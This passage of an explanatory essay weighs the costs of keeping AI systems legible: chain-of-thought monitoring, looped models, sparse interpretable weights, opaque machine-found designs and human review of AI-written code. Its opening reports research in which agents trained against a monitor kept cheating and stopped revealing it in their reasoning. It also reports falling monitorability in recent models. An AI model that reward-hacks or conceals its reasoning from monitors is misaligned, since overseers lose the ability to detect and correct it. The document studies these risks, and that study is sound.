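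Developers can also penalise the agent in training whenever the monitor flags a problem. *CoT Monitoring* reports that a little of this training produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but with too much, the agents continued to cheat at a significant rate and stopped revealing it in their reasoning. Because a developer cannot easily tell when that has happened, the researchers suggest accepting a "monitorability tax", which means leaving the chain of thought free of strong training pressure and giving up the improvements that such pressure might bring.

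This advice conflicts with the 2024 prover-verifier method, which trains the reasoning text to be convincing. Kirchner and colleagues foresaw the problem and gave it as one reason to prefer a separate translator. A developer could leave the original reasoning alone for the monitor and give the user the translation.

The monitorability tax can also be extra computing. More capable models may write less because they make fewer mistakes to correct. A smaller model that reasons at length might therefore show more of its working than a larger one with the same score, but the developer would pay for the extra text.

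Many models have produced fairly readable reasoning without any special effort to make it so. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, researchers at Google DeepMind asked a language model to score other models' reasoning for legibility and coverage. After checking the method on texts they had deliberately damaged, they found that several leading models of 2025 received high scores for their reasoning on difficult benchmarks. The method measures what models write by default, so it does not show how they would behave if they tried to evade a monitor.

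*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that training models on problems with checkable answers can make their reasoning easier to monitor without a separate effort. It multiplies the share of relevant cases that a monitor flags by the share of other cases that it clears, so a monitor that flags 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. The 2024 result, in which similar training made solutions unreadable, does not necessarily contradict this, because it used a different measure. A person with 45 seconds can fail to follow a long, rambling text that still contains the sentence a monitoring model needs.

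More recent evidence is less reassuring. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra, the company's current flagship, is substantially less monitorable than earlier models. It also cites findings that Astra can solve complex problems without writing any chain of thought. One possible explanation is that Astra is more capable. Another is that it does more of its reasoning in hidden vectors, the lists of numbers that pass between a model's layers, though it is only speculation that Astra uses a looped design.

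### Reasoning in hidden vectors

An ordinary language model runs its layers once for each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token, and the extra passes produce no text for anyone to read. The larger of ByteDance's Ouro models runs its 48 layers four times, which makes it as deep as a model with 192 layers.

Loops let a small model perform as well as a larger one. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched models of up to 12 billion on a wide range of tests. The paper attributes this to better use of knowledge, since the looped models could not store more of it. In *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026), an Ouro model with additional training solved 26.7% of the problems from a 2026 mathematics competition. An ordinary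 model with 4 billion parameters solved 3.33%, and one with 1.7 billion solved none. But the looped model used substantially more computing for each token, and the models were trained differently.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) makes a better-controlled comparison on simple reasoning tasks. A looped model did about as well as an ordinary model of the same total depth, even though the ordinary model had several times as many parameters. The two use about the same amount of computing, so a developer who avoids loops need not lose much reasoning ability, but has to store a much bigger model. The bigger model was also better at memorising facts and predicting ordinary text.

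Whether loops make the written reasoning less informative is a separate question, because Ouro's reasoning models still write chains of thought. Wang and colleagues tested this by slipping a hint into a question and checking whether the model's reasoning revealed that it had used the hint. Their score is

M = min(F / R, 1), where R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

Here p₁ and p₀ are the model's success rates with and without the hint, so R is the smallest share of successes with the hint that must depend on it. F is the share of those successes in which a monitor detects the model's reliance on the hint. If a hint raises the success rate from 40% to 80%, at least half of the successes depend on it. If the monitor detects reliance in 40% of the successes, the score is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

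In one test, the researchers told the model not to mention the hint and increased the number of loops from four to eight. The smaller Ouro model's monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The other five tasks showed no consistent decline. The extra loops made some of the reasoning harder to monitor, while accuracy remained similar on most tasks. This does not prove that models lose nothing when their reasoning must be readable, because four loops is Ouro's default and a model trained to use eight might gain more from them.

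Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped models were less monitorable overall. The accuracy that ordinary models give up by not looping therefore isn't simply a legibility tax, and an agreement to keep AI reasoning readable would have to do more than ban loops. But all of these models are tiny compared with Astra, and larger ones may need to write less down.

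### Making the weights readable

The most ambitious approach is to build a model whose internal calculations people can read. In an ordinary "dense" model, almost every weight is in use, and a single neuron may take part in many unrelated calculations. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small OpenAI models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

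The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without raising its error above a fixed level, then counted the connections in the circuit that remained. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

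The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later part of the model copies that record to where the string must close. Another circuit tracks lists inside lists by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. This circuit is fully legible, since people could follow its calculation and find an error in it. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause the model to close it wrongly, and it did. Long lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability.

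Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as dense models of comparable ability. On Leike's measure, a hundredfold increase in the computation needed to use a model is a performance tax of 9,900%. Gao and colleagues expect better methods to reduce the extra computation, but they think sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones or to match the best models.

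Following a model also takes human labour. The researchers took about a day to explain each circuit by hand, and they chose three that looked simple. The quotation-mark neurons and channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, but the main channels of the bracket circuit have 283. The researchers also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they acknowledge that capable models may do some things in ways that can't be described simply.

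Making a sparse model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both its ability and its legibility. This is encouraging for research, but sparse models still require extra computation. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in dense models. But a single weight can contribute to many circuits and do something different in each, so a list of explanations for individual weights would not explain the whole model.

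Sparse models can also help people understand dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate between their internal signals. When they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and used a bridge to make the matching change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. They suggest using this method to study a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, which would take far fewer resources than making an entire leading model readable.

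### The measured taxes

The losses in the table are not directly comparable, because each study used a different standard of legibility. Only the 2024 experiment timed ordinary readers as they looked for mistakes, and it found a substantial loss of accuracy. The two results close to zero come from tests that used models as the readers.

| What people or models can check | Measured cost | Measure of legibility |
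|---|---|---|
| Solutions from a single prover (Kirchner and colleagues) | About 60% correct instead of 80% | Contractors' accuracy and speed with a 45-second limit |
| Solutions from a single prover (Kim and Lee's version) | 22.3% correct instead of 57.0% | Scores from a small verifier model |
| Solutions rewritten by a translator (Kim and Lee) | 56.9% correct instead of 57.0%, plus the computing for the translation | Scores from a small verifier model |
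| Reasoning with four hidden loops instead of eight (Wang and colleagues) | Little or no accuracy on most tasks | How often a monitor model sees that an answer relied on a hint |
| Weights (Gao and colleagues) | 100 to 1,000 times the computing for comparable ability | Number of connections in the circuit for a simple task |

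## How much better are machine-found designs that nobody can explain?

The losses measured so far came from making language models easier to follow. Engineers can also estimate the legibility tax by letting a computer search freely for a design and comparing the result with the best design that people understand.

A computer's lead over human designers counts as a legibility tax only while engineers can't explain why its design is better. Once they can, the design becomes legible and the tax shrinks. Some machine-found designs are readable but unexplained. An engineer can identify every part and check it against known rules, but can't say why the arrangement works so well. Other designs are unreadable, because nobody can follow how the parts produce the result.

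### Stockfish's two evaluations

The clearest measurement comes from chess. Stockfish, a free chess engine, looks many moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. It used to score them with a hand-written formula that gave points for features such as a safe king or an advanced pawn. In August 2020 its developers added a neural network with about ten million weights to score positions. A programmer can read the old formula line by line, but nobody can say why the network gives a position a particular score.

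The developers tested the new version against the old one in 60,000 fast games. The new version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a gain of about 93 points on the Elo scale that chess players use to rate strength. A player with that lead should score about 63% of the available points. In another 40,000 games, with more processing power and twice as much time, the gain was 89 points.

This is a good estimate because both versions used the same search and had the same thinking time, and the hand-written formula was a strong baseline that volunteers had refined for more than a decade. Leike's measure expresses the gain as extra thinking time. If doubling the thinking time adds 60 Elo points (an assumed figure), the old version would need almost three times as long to match the new one, which is a tax of nearly 200%.

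The old formula was not fully legible, because automatic tuning had set many of its numbers, and people may still be able to write a better formula that is just as readable. The new version was only partly opaque, because its search remained ordinary code. The 93 points are therefore the loss from keeping one component readable.

For a time Stockfish used both evaluations, with the hand-written formula scoring lopsided positions, where its speed mattered more than its accuracy. In July 2023 the developers deleted the formula because they no longer wanted to maintain it. They estimated that it was still worth roughly 2 Elo points but made up about a quarter of the program's code. Ease of maintenance is usually a reason to prefer legible code, but here the legible formula added maintenance work because it had become an extra component.

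### Surprising designs that people can read

AlphaDev, a system that Google DeepMind described in 2023, searched for faster ways to sort very short lists. Larger sorts call these routines constantly, so programmers had already optimized them. AlphaDev built each routine one processor instruction at a time and was trained with rewards for correct and fast results. It used 17 instructions to sort three numbers, compared with 18 in the best human version, and 42 instead of 46 to sort five. It found no improvement for four numbers. DeepMind reported that the new routines made sorting up to 70% faster for short lists, but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items.

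People soon understood the improvement, and the developers of a widely used C++ library adopted AlphaDev's routines. One human routine found the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C, after an earlier step had ensured that B was no larger than C. AlphaDev's version compared only A and B, which saved an instruction. Anyone who knows the processor's instructions can follow this, and a tester can try all 13 possible orderings of three numbers, counting ties. The legibility tax is therefore zero here, and the company in the sorting example at the start would not have to choose between speed and understanding.

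NASA's antenna for the Space Technology 5 mission (ST5) is harder to explain. Each of the mission's three small satellites needed two antennas that could send and receive evenly in almost every direction as it spun. A contractor had designed a conventional one, with four wires wound in a helix. Linden, Hornby and colleagues instead used an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with random designs, scores them, and makes altered copies of the best over many generations. Each design was a list of instructions for adding a length of wire or turning in a new direction, and a simulator calculated how well the resulting antenna would work.

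On a mock-up of the satellite, two of the contractor's antennas achieved 38% efficiency, one of each type achieved 80%, and two evolved antennas achieved 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with about five for the conventional one. When NASA changed the satellites' orbit, which changed the antenna's requirements, the team evolved and built a new prototype within a month. The mission launched in March 2006.

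The antenna looks like a bent paper clip, and an engineer can measure every bend but can't say what each one is for. That hardly mattered to NASA, because an antenna has only a few important behaviours, mainly its signal strength at each angle and frequency, and the team could measure those in a test chamber before launch.

Engineers at Princeton University took a similar approach to wireless chips that work at very high radio frequencies. In research published in December 2024, they trained a neural network to predict how a pattern of metal would behave, then used an evolutionary algorithm to find patterns that behaved as required. They made a handful of the designs, which worked. Princeton University (2025) says the layouts defy intuition but outperform traditional chips.

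Kaushik Sengupta, who led the Princeton research, said of the AI-generated chip designs, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better" (The Engineer, *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*). A conventional designer combines standard shapes with known roles, such as an antenna or a filter, but the Princeton patterns look random, and no region has an obvious function. The physics is still well understood, so an engineer can simulate a pattern or measure the finished chip.

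The clearest published gain is in design time, though its size depends on the comparison. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* compares hours of computing with weeks of human work, while Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design* compares minutes with the weeks that conventional algorithms may take. Neither figure measures the legibility tax on performance. A fast search restricted to recognisable shapes might save nearly as much time, and comparing the best chip from that search with the best random-looking one would show how much the restriction reduces performance.

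### Thompson's circuit

The best-known unreadable design comes from Thompson (1996), *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, which used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The circuit ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by software. The algorithm could use a 10-by-10 corner of the chip, with no clock or external timing parts. Each cell reacted in a few nanoseconds, about a hundred thousand times faster than the tones the circuit had to distinguish, and many people thought the task impossible.

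Thompson tested every candidate on the physical chip instead of in a simulation. With 50 circuits in each generation and five seconds per test, the experiment took two to three weeks. The first generation could not do the task at all. By about generation 4,100, the output was steady at five volts for one tone and zero for the other.

The final circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells, and some of those had no connected path to the output. When Thompson held these cells at a constant value, the circuit worked less well, and in one case much less well. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. The algorithm had used logic cells as analogue components, which the chip's designers had not intended.

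Thompson's explanation for why a person would not have found this circuit also shows how a legibility tax can arise. Engineers divide a system into parts they can understand separately, restrict how the parts interact, and combine them into larger parts. This makes design manageable but excludes every circuit that depends on the interactions they restricted. Thompson thought his circuit used significantly less silicon than a human design would, but he had no human design to compare it with and admitted that a "genius" designer might prove him wrong.

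The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked across the ten-degree temperature range of the experiment, but its output became unsteady at 43 °C, with a light bulb next to the chip, and at 23.5 °C, with the laboratory windows open. When Thompson moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. It also performed worse in later tests on a second chip of the same type. The popular story that the circuit works on only one chip in the world overstates this dependence. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new position, and a hundred more generations restored perfect performance.

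Analysts eventually explained how most of the circuit turned a slight timing difference into a clean output, and why the unconnected cells mattered. They never found out how it measured the length of a pulse, because all detectable activity stopped during the pulse. The circuit failed in simulation, and again when they rebuilt it from separate components.

### Gravitational-wave detectors

The largest reported gains come from physics. A gravitational-wave detector such as LIGO sends laser light along two four-kilometre arms and looks for changes in their relative length smaller than the width of a proton. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; published in a physics journal in 2025) describes a search for better arrangements of lasers and mirrors.

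The search began with a large grid of mirrors and beam splitters (partly reflecting surfaces that divide a beam). Making a mirror completely transparent has the same effect as removing it, so the software could create new layouts by adjusting numbers. The software ran a thousand optimisations in parallel and removed parts that contributed nothing. After about 1.5 million processor-hours, it had found more than 50 layouts that outperformed the baseline.

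That baseline was Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO detectors. The researchers optimised more than 50 of its settings separately for each type of signal, so a new layout could not outperform it merely because of better settings. The table gives the largest improvement in sensitivity they found for each target.

| Target | Frequencies | Gain over original Voyager | Gain over optimised Voyager |
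|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose detector | 20–5,000 Hz | 6.8 times | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 9.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 5.0 times | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 9.0 times | 5.3 times |

Better settings for the human layout account for most of the 9.5-times gain that a less careful comparison would have credited to the new low-frequency layout. Even the last column shows peak gains, and the average gain for supernovae was only 1.6 times.

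Rana Adhikari, a physicist at Caltech, says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that the first layouts were "really not comprehensible by people". His team took months to understand one of them. It had an unusual extra three-kilometre loop for the light, which seemed to reduce quantum noise in a way that Russian physicists had proposed decades earlier but nobody had tried. Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had known of the idea. That gain is much smaller than those in the table, but the estimate is also a more modest claim, about the existing detector.

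Krenn and his co-authors simplified three of the layouts by hand and explained how they work. For the neutron-star design, they gave up half the sensitivity to get a simpler layout, which makes it one of the few cases with a direct estimate of the legibility tax. The original layout was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the optimised Voyager. The number of events a detector can observe grows with the cube of its sensitivity, so the original should see about 69 times as many mergers as Voyager. If the loss is even across the frequency band, the simplified one should see about 9 times as many. The simpler design would therefore miss most of the mergers the original could detect, but it would still be far better than the detector people had designed without help. Some of the loss may also come from making the detector practical to build, which was another reason to simplify it.

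These gains exist only in simulation, but a related design has worked in a physical experiment. Krenn's group used similar software to look for a way to entangle two particles of light that have never interacted. The design it produced looked so unfamiliar that Krenn was convinced it was wrong, until a mathematical analysis showed why it should work. Quanta Magazine reports that a team in China built the experiment in December 2024 and confirmed the result.

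Later research has made the searches faster and broader. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) trains a neural network to imitate the slow physics simulator. Searching with the network finds better designs within hours than direct optimisation finds in five days. The network is a black box, but the simulator checks its proposals, so an error in the network wastes time without making a bad design look good. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) introduces IfoScout, which can also choose between materials and configurations, within limits that people set. Its simulation models the detector only in broad outline, so any advantage it finds will need confirmation in more detailed models.

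The strongest result from a real detector is in its controls, where LIGO says an AI algorithm reduced the mirrors' motion 30 to 100 times more than traditional methods alone. The algorithm is still a proof of concept.

### Weak baselines and unreported failures

A list of famous successes exaggerates the average gain because researchers seldom publish searches that found nothing, and journalists seldom write about them. Thompson mentions that his earlier attempts failed because they scored a circuit only on whether its output was above or below a threshold, so small improvements didn't raise the score. He eventually succeeded, but Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*, written 25 years later, observes that evolvable hardware had apparently still not found a mainstream use.

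The human design used for comparison can also be weak. The ST5 contractor produced only one antenna, of a conventional type, and another engineer might have done much better. AlphaDev was compared with code that experts had improved for years, and its gains were correspondingly small. Even so, the programmer Cassio Neri soon reported a routine for sorting three numbers that was shorter and faster than AlphaDev's.

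The longest dispute over a baseline concerns Google's method for arranging the large blocks on a computer chip. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Google researchers reported that a system trained by reinforcement learning could match or beat human experts' layouts within six hours. Critics, including Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, reimplemented the method and found that simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, often did as well or better. They also objected that outsiders could not examine the human layouts, which belonged to Google. The company replied that the critics had skipped the system's preliminary training on other chips, used much less computing power and stopped too early. *Nature* investigated, let the paper stand and published an addendum in 2024.

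Google still uses reinforcement learning to lay out its own AI chips, which is some evidence that the method works. But only a public comparison with the best commercial tools, on the same chips and with equal computing power, would settle how much it improves the layouts. If simulated annealing performs as well, Google's result shows no advantage for reinforcement learning. It also leaves open how much performance would be lost by requiring layouts that engineers can explain, because simulated annealing's layouts are no more legible.

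The gain in chess stands despite both objections, because anyone can download both versions and replay the match. But the objections do weaken any general estimate based on antennas and chips.

### Where the gains are large and where designs break

Krenn and colleagues list three conditions for this kind of search to succeed: an enormous number of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a precise objective. Chess, antennas and detectors meet all three. Sorting three numbers also meets them, for practical purposes, but the gain there was a single instruction. A search can work when these conditions are met, but the size of the gain also depends on how much people have missed.

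People seem to overlook the most when many parts affect one another, as in a radio-frequency circuit or a chess position. The usual method of dividing a problem into separate parts works badly there. Most business software is made of modules that programmers have deliberately kept separate, and its requirements are much vaguer than "win the game", so a gain as large as Stockfish's is less likely for a payroll system than for a video encoder or the inner loop of a simulation.

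The designs that broke did so when they were used in conditions that differed from those of the search. Nothing in Thompson's algorithm penalised circuits that relied on the temperature of his laboratory. When Krenn and colleagues measured sensitivity at too few frequencies, their software produced designs with narrow peaks at exactly those frequencies, and they had to measure at a hundred to prevent this. They also found that some of their simplified designs would have unacceptable thermal noise, mainly because of very short gaps between mirrors. They understood what those gaps did, so they knew to repeat the optimisation with a minimum length of five metres instead of ten centimetres.

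Manufacturing can create the same problem. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* reports that some beam splitters in the new detectors must match their specified reflectivity to within about 0.1%, while other parts can be off by 10%. An engineer has to know which parts need the tighter tolerance before ordering them, though they can compensate for many of the errors by adjusting the remaining settings.

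Wider testing can replace some of this understanding. Thompson proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, from different batches and at different temperatures and voltages, so that only a design that worked on all of them would score well. He warned that this might fail, because nobody can test every combination. The tests would also miss a fault that appears once a year, since each lasts only a few seconds. The later analysis of his circuit addressed that risk by showing that every high half of the input wave returns the whole circuit to the same stable state, so a fault is very unlikely to build up over time. The analysts established this without knowing how the circuit measured the tone.

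## How much time does human review take when AI writes the code?

In code review, a colleague reads a pull request before approving it. This is often the only time anyone but the author has to understand the code. Review delays finished changes and takes up reviewers' working hours, and those hours are a development tax in Leike's sense.

Reading code and waiting for reviews already took considerable time before coding agents arrived. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, puts the reading at 10 to 15% of working hours in large organisations, citing a 2018 study of Google. That is four to six hours of a 40-hour week. He adds that authors routinely wait more than a day for useful feedback. Reviewers catch some defects, keep the style consistent and learn what their colleagues are changing. Catching defects is a main reason for doing reviews, but research he cites found that most comments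 concern style, small improvements and what the code is meant to do.

Agents write code much faster than people, but people still read at the same speed.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, from a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was labelling about 90% of new pull requests as AI-authored.

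Comparing developers who used AI with those who did not would have been misleading, because early adopters were already much more productive than their colleagues. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's monthly output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. If an adopter's output rose by 30% while that of the colleagues rose by 10%, the method would credit AI with a rise of about 18% (1.30 / 1.10). In its simplest form, the model is

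log(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + βAᵢₜ + εᵢₜ,

where yᵢₜ is the number of pull requests that developer i opened in month t. The term αᵢ captures the developer's usual output, δₜ captures anything that affected everyone that month, and εᵢₜ is the remaining error. Aᵢₜ is 1 if the developer was using AI and 0 otherwise, so using AI multiplies output by e^β.

The researchers also modeled the effect of accumulated use. In their main estimate, output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and was 46% above its earlier level with the amount of use typical in April 2026. The raw figures rose more, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month per active developer, but they include company-wide changes that may have had other causes. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI. Estimates of the average effect ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the method, and one was not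 statistically significant.

The change in reviewers' workload is much clearer. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A substantive review (at least one written comment) | about 39% | about 21% |
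| Only a silent approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages don't show how much the totals changed. For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now had 310. About 65 of them received written comments from a person, up from 39, so reviewers were doing more substantive work than before. But 99 received no human review, up from 11, so the number of unreviewed pull requests was almost as high as the previous total. To keep substantive reviews at 39%, people would have had to comment on about 121 pull requests, nearly twice as many as they did.

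AI-labelled pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. They received 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision, which suggests that reviewers spent longer on them without finding more to send back. The company chose which changes to label, so this is a correlation and not necessarily an effect of AI.

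Pull requests that received a substantive review still took longer to finish in 2026 than before the surge. Before the surge, 90% of them were finished within about 63 hours of the first commit (a saved change to the code). That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was about 73 hours in 2026. Overall delivery sped up again only because more changes skipped substantive human review.

### What the quality measures miss

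He et al. found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. In the week after an AI-labelled change, the developer who made it was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. Developers who made AI-labelled changes therefore seem to have been busier in general, rather than especially busy fixing mistakes.

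These are coarse measures. A revert happens only after someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. A bug that corrupts one customer record in ten thousand might go unnoticed for months, and a security hole might stay hidden until someone exploits it. The revert share can also fall because the number of other pull requests grows. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, while pull requests of all kinds rose 1.8-fold.

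The researchers acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability. The results are good evidence against an immediate collapse in quality, but poor evidence about comprehension debt, because that debt appears later, when somebody has to change the code. Comprehension debt is the extra work created by accepting code that nobody on the team understands.

### Do people review AI-written code more carefully?

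The trend is different in public projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones. The difference may be because volunteers who maintain a public project can turn away changes they have no time to read, whereas the company had a target for merging them.

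Even this finding depends on who counts as a reviewer. In 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the one who had asked the agent to write it. Agent-written code receives more independent review than human-written code if that person counts as an independent reviewer, and less otherwise. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more agent-written code over time and commented on it less.

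Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. When part of a change remained uncertain, 43.9% said they would usually block it if AI had written it, compared with 19.4% if a person had. But these answers are self-reported, and workload may keep reviewers from being this strict. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), based on the same survey, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. At the company He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled.

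Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a short code revision. Labelling the revision as human or AI work made no detectable difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If that holds for whole pull requests, asking agents for simpler code would help reviewers more than a label would.

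AI-written code is hard to review for several possible reasons. Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads and found that developers often complained that the code looks polished enough to make reviewers less careful. Developers also said that nobody can explain why an agent chose a particular design, so the reviewer has to work out the intention from the code. The researchers present these reasons as hypotheses for others to test. Studies differ on whether AI-generated code needs more rounds of review. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found it needed 11.8% more, whereas He and colleagues found no increase.

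### More code, but few extra releases

If people are holding up delivery, AI should increase the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tested this with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, matching those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. The number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases by 30%. On four app marketplaces, the number of new apps increased moderately, but total app use did not increase.

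Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. An elasticity of zero would mean the two must be combined in fixed proportions, and higher values mean one can more easily replace the other. In a standard economic formula that weights the two equally, an elasticity of 0.25 means that doubling AI effort without adding human effort raises output by 21%, while increasing AI effort tenfold raises it by only 26%.

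Review is only part of this human bottleneck. Quartz (2026) reports that developers using conversational assistants wrote 741% more lines of code but submitted only 65% more code for review and made 20% more releases. Most of the gain therefore disappeared before review. Some of the extra lines may have been discarded experiments or wordier code, so it would be wrong to count the whole gap between code and releases as a legibility tax.

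### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows why review matters more as other work gets faster. If step k takes a share pₖ of the original time and becomes sₖ times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / (p₁/s₁ + p₂/s₂ + …)

times faster. Suppose that writing code takes 50% of delivery time, review 15% and other work, such as planning and testing, 35%. If AI makes writing ten times faster, the job takes 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.55 of the original time, which is a speed-up of 1.8 times. Without review it would take 0.40, a speed-up of 2.5 times.

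| What becomes ten times faster | Speed-up with human review | Speed-up without it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1.8 times | 2.5 times |
| Writing and other work | 4.3 times | 11.8 times |

Review takes the same number of hours in both rows. Dropping it would make delivery about 38% faster in the first row and nearly three times as fast in the second. A team that kept its old review process could never deliver more than 6.7 times as fast as before, however fast everything else became.

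The shares are illustrative, and writing may take much less than half the time. The blog post *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* cites the consulting firm Bain as putting writing and testing together at 25 to 35%. If writing took 30% and other work 55%, a tenfold speed-up of writing would make delivery 1.4 times as fast with review and 1.7 times as fast without it. The post supports its claim of a review bottleneck with data from Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. That sample is far larger than He and colleagues' sample from one company, but Faros AI is a vendor with a commercial interest in the results. Both datasets are private, but the company in He and colleagues' study took no part in analysing the data.

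The calculation also treats review only as a delay, so it gives the legibility tax before subtracting any time that review saves. If reviewers prevent mistakes that would take longer to repair than to catch, dropping review slows the team down. Faster agents make this slowdown less likely when they can also do the repairs, but they can't undo some mistakes, such as a leak of customer data.

### Reading the Bun port

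Bun is a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs. In 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, and that he did much of the work with a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model.

Agents running in parallel translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Each commit went through two adversarial AI reviews. The translated program did not compile at first, and Claude took about 12 more hours to fix about 1,600 errors.

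At an assumed 400 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need about 1,340 hours to read as many lines as the original contained, though reading speed varies greatly with the code and the depth of reading. That is 223 six-hour days for one person, or full-time work for about 20 people throughout the 11 days. At the $100 an hour used in the sorting example, the review would cost $134,000. A developer who spent 15% of a 40-hour week on review would need more than four years. Even at 1,000 lines an hour, which is closer to skimming, the review would take eight people the whole 11 days.

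A port is unusually easy to check without reading the code, because engineers can run it alongside the old program and compare their behavior, which isn't possible with a new product. By 19 July, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) had found 563 Rust file names inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices. Anthropic was evidently confident enough to release it, but a few weeks of use reveal little about rare faults or how easy the code will be for people to maintain.

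### Should mandatory human review end?

Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argues that teams should stop requiring people to review routine changes. He thinks agents can already do everything reviewers do at lower cost, including finding defects, enforcing style and explaining changes to the team. He argues that human review of AI-written code does not work because reviewers faced with too much plausible code approve whatever passes the tests. He also thinks that as agents leave fewer defects for people to find, human review is no longer worth doing. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architectures and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible.

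The rise in silent approvals at He and colleagues' company supports his point about overloaded reviewers. His point about cost is also plausible. By April 2026, the company was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code. If a developer spends 10 to 15% of a 160-hour month on review, that time costs $1,600 to $2,400 at $100 an hour, or two to three times as much.

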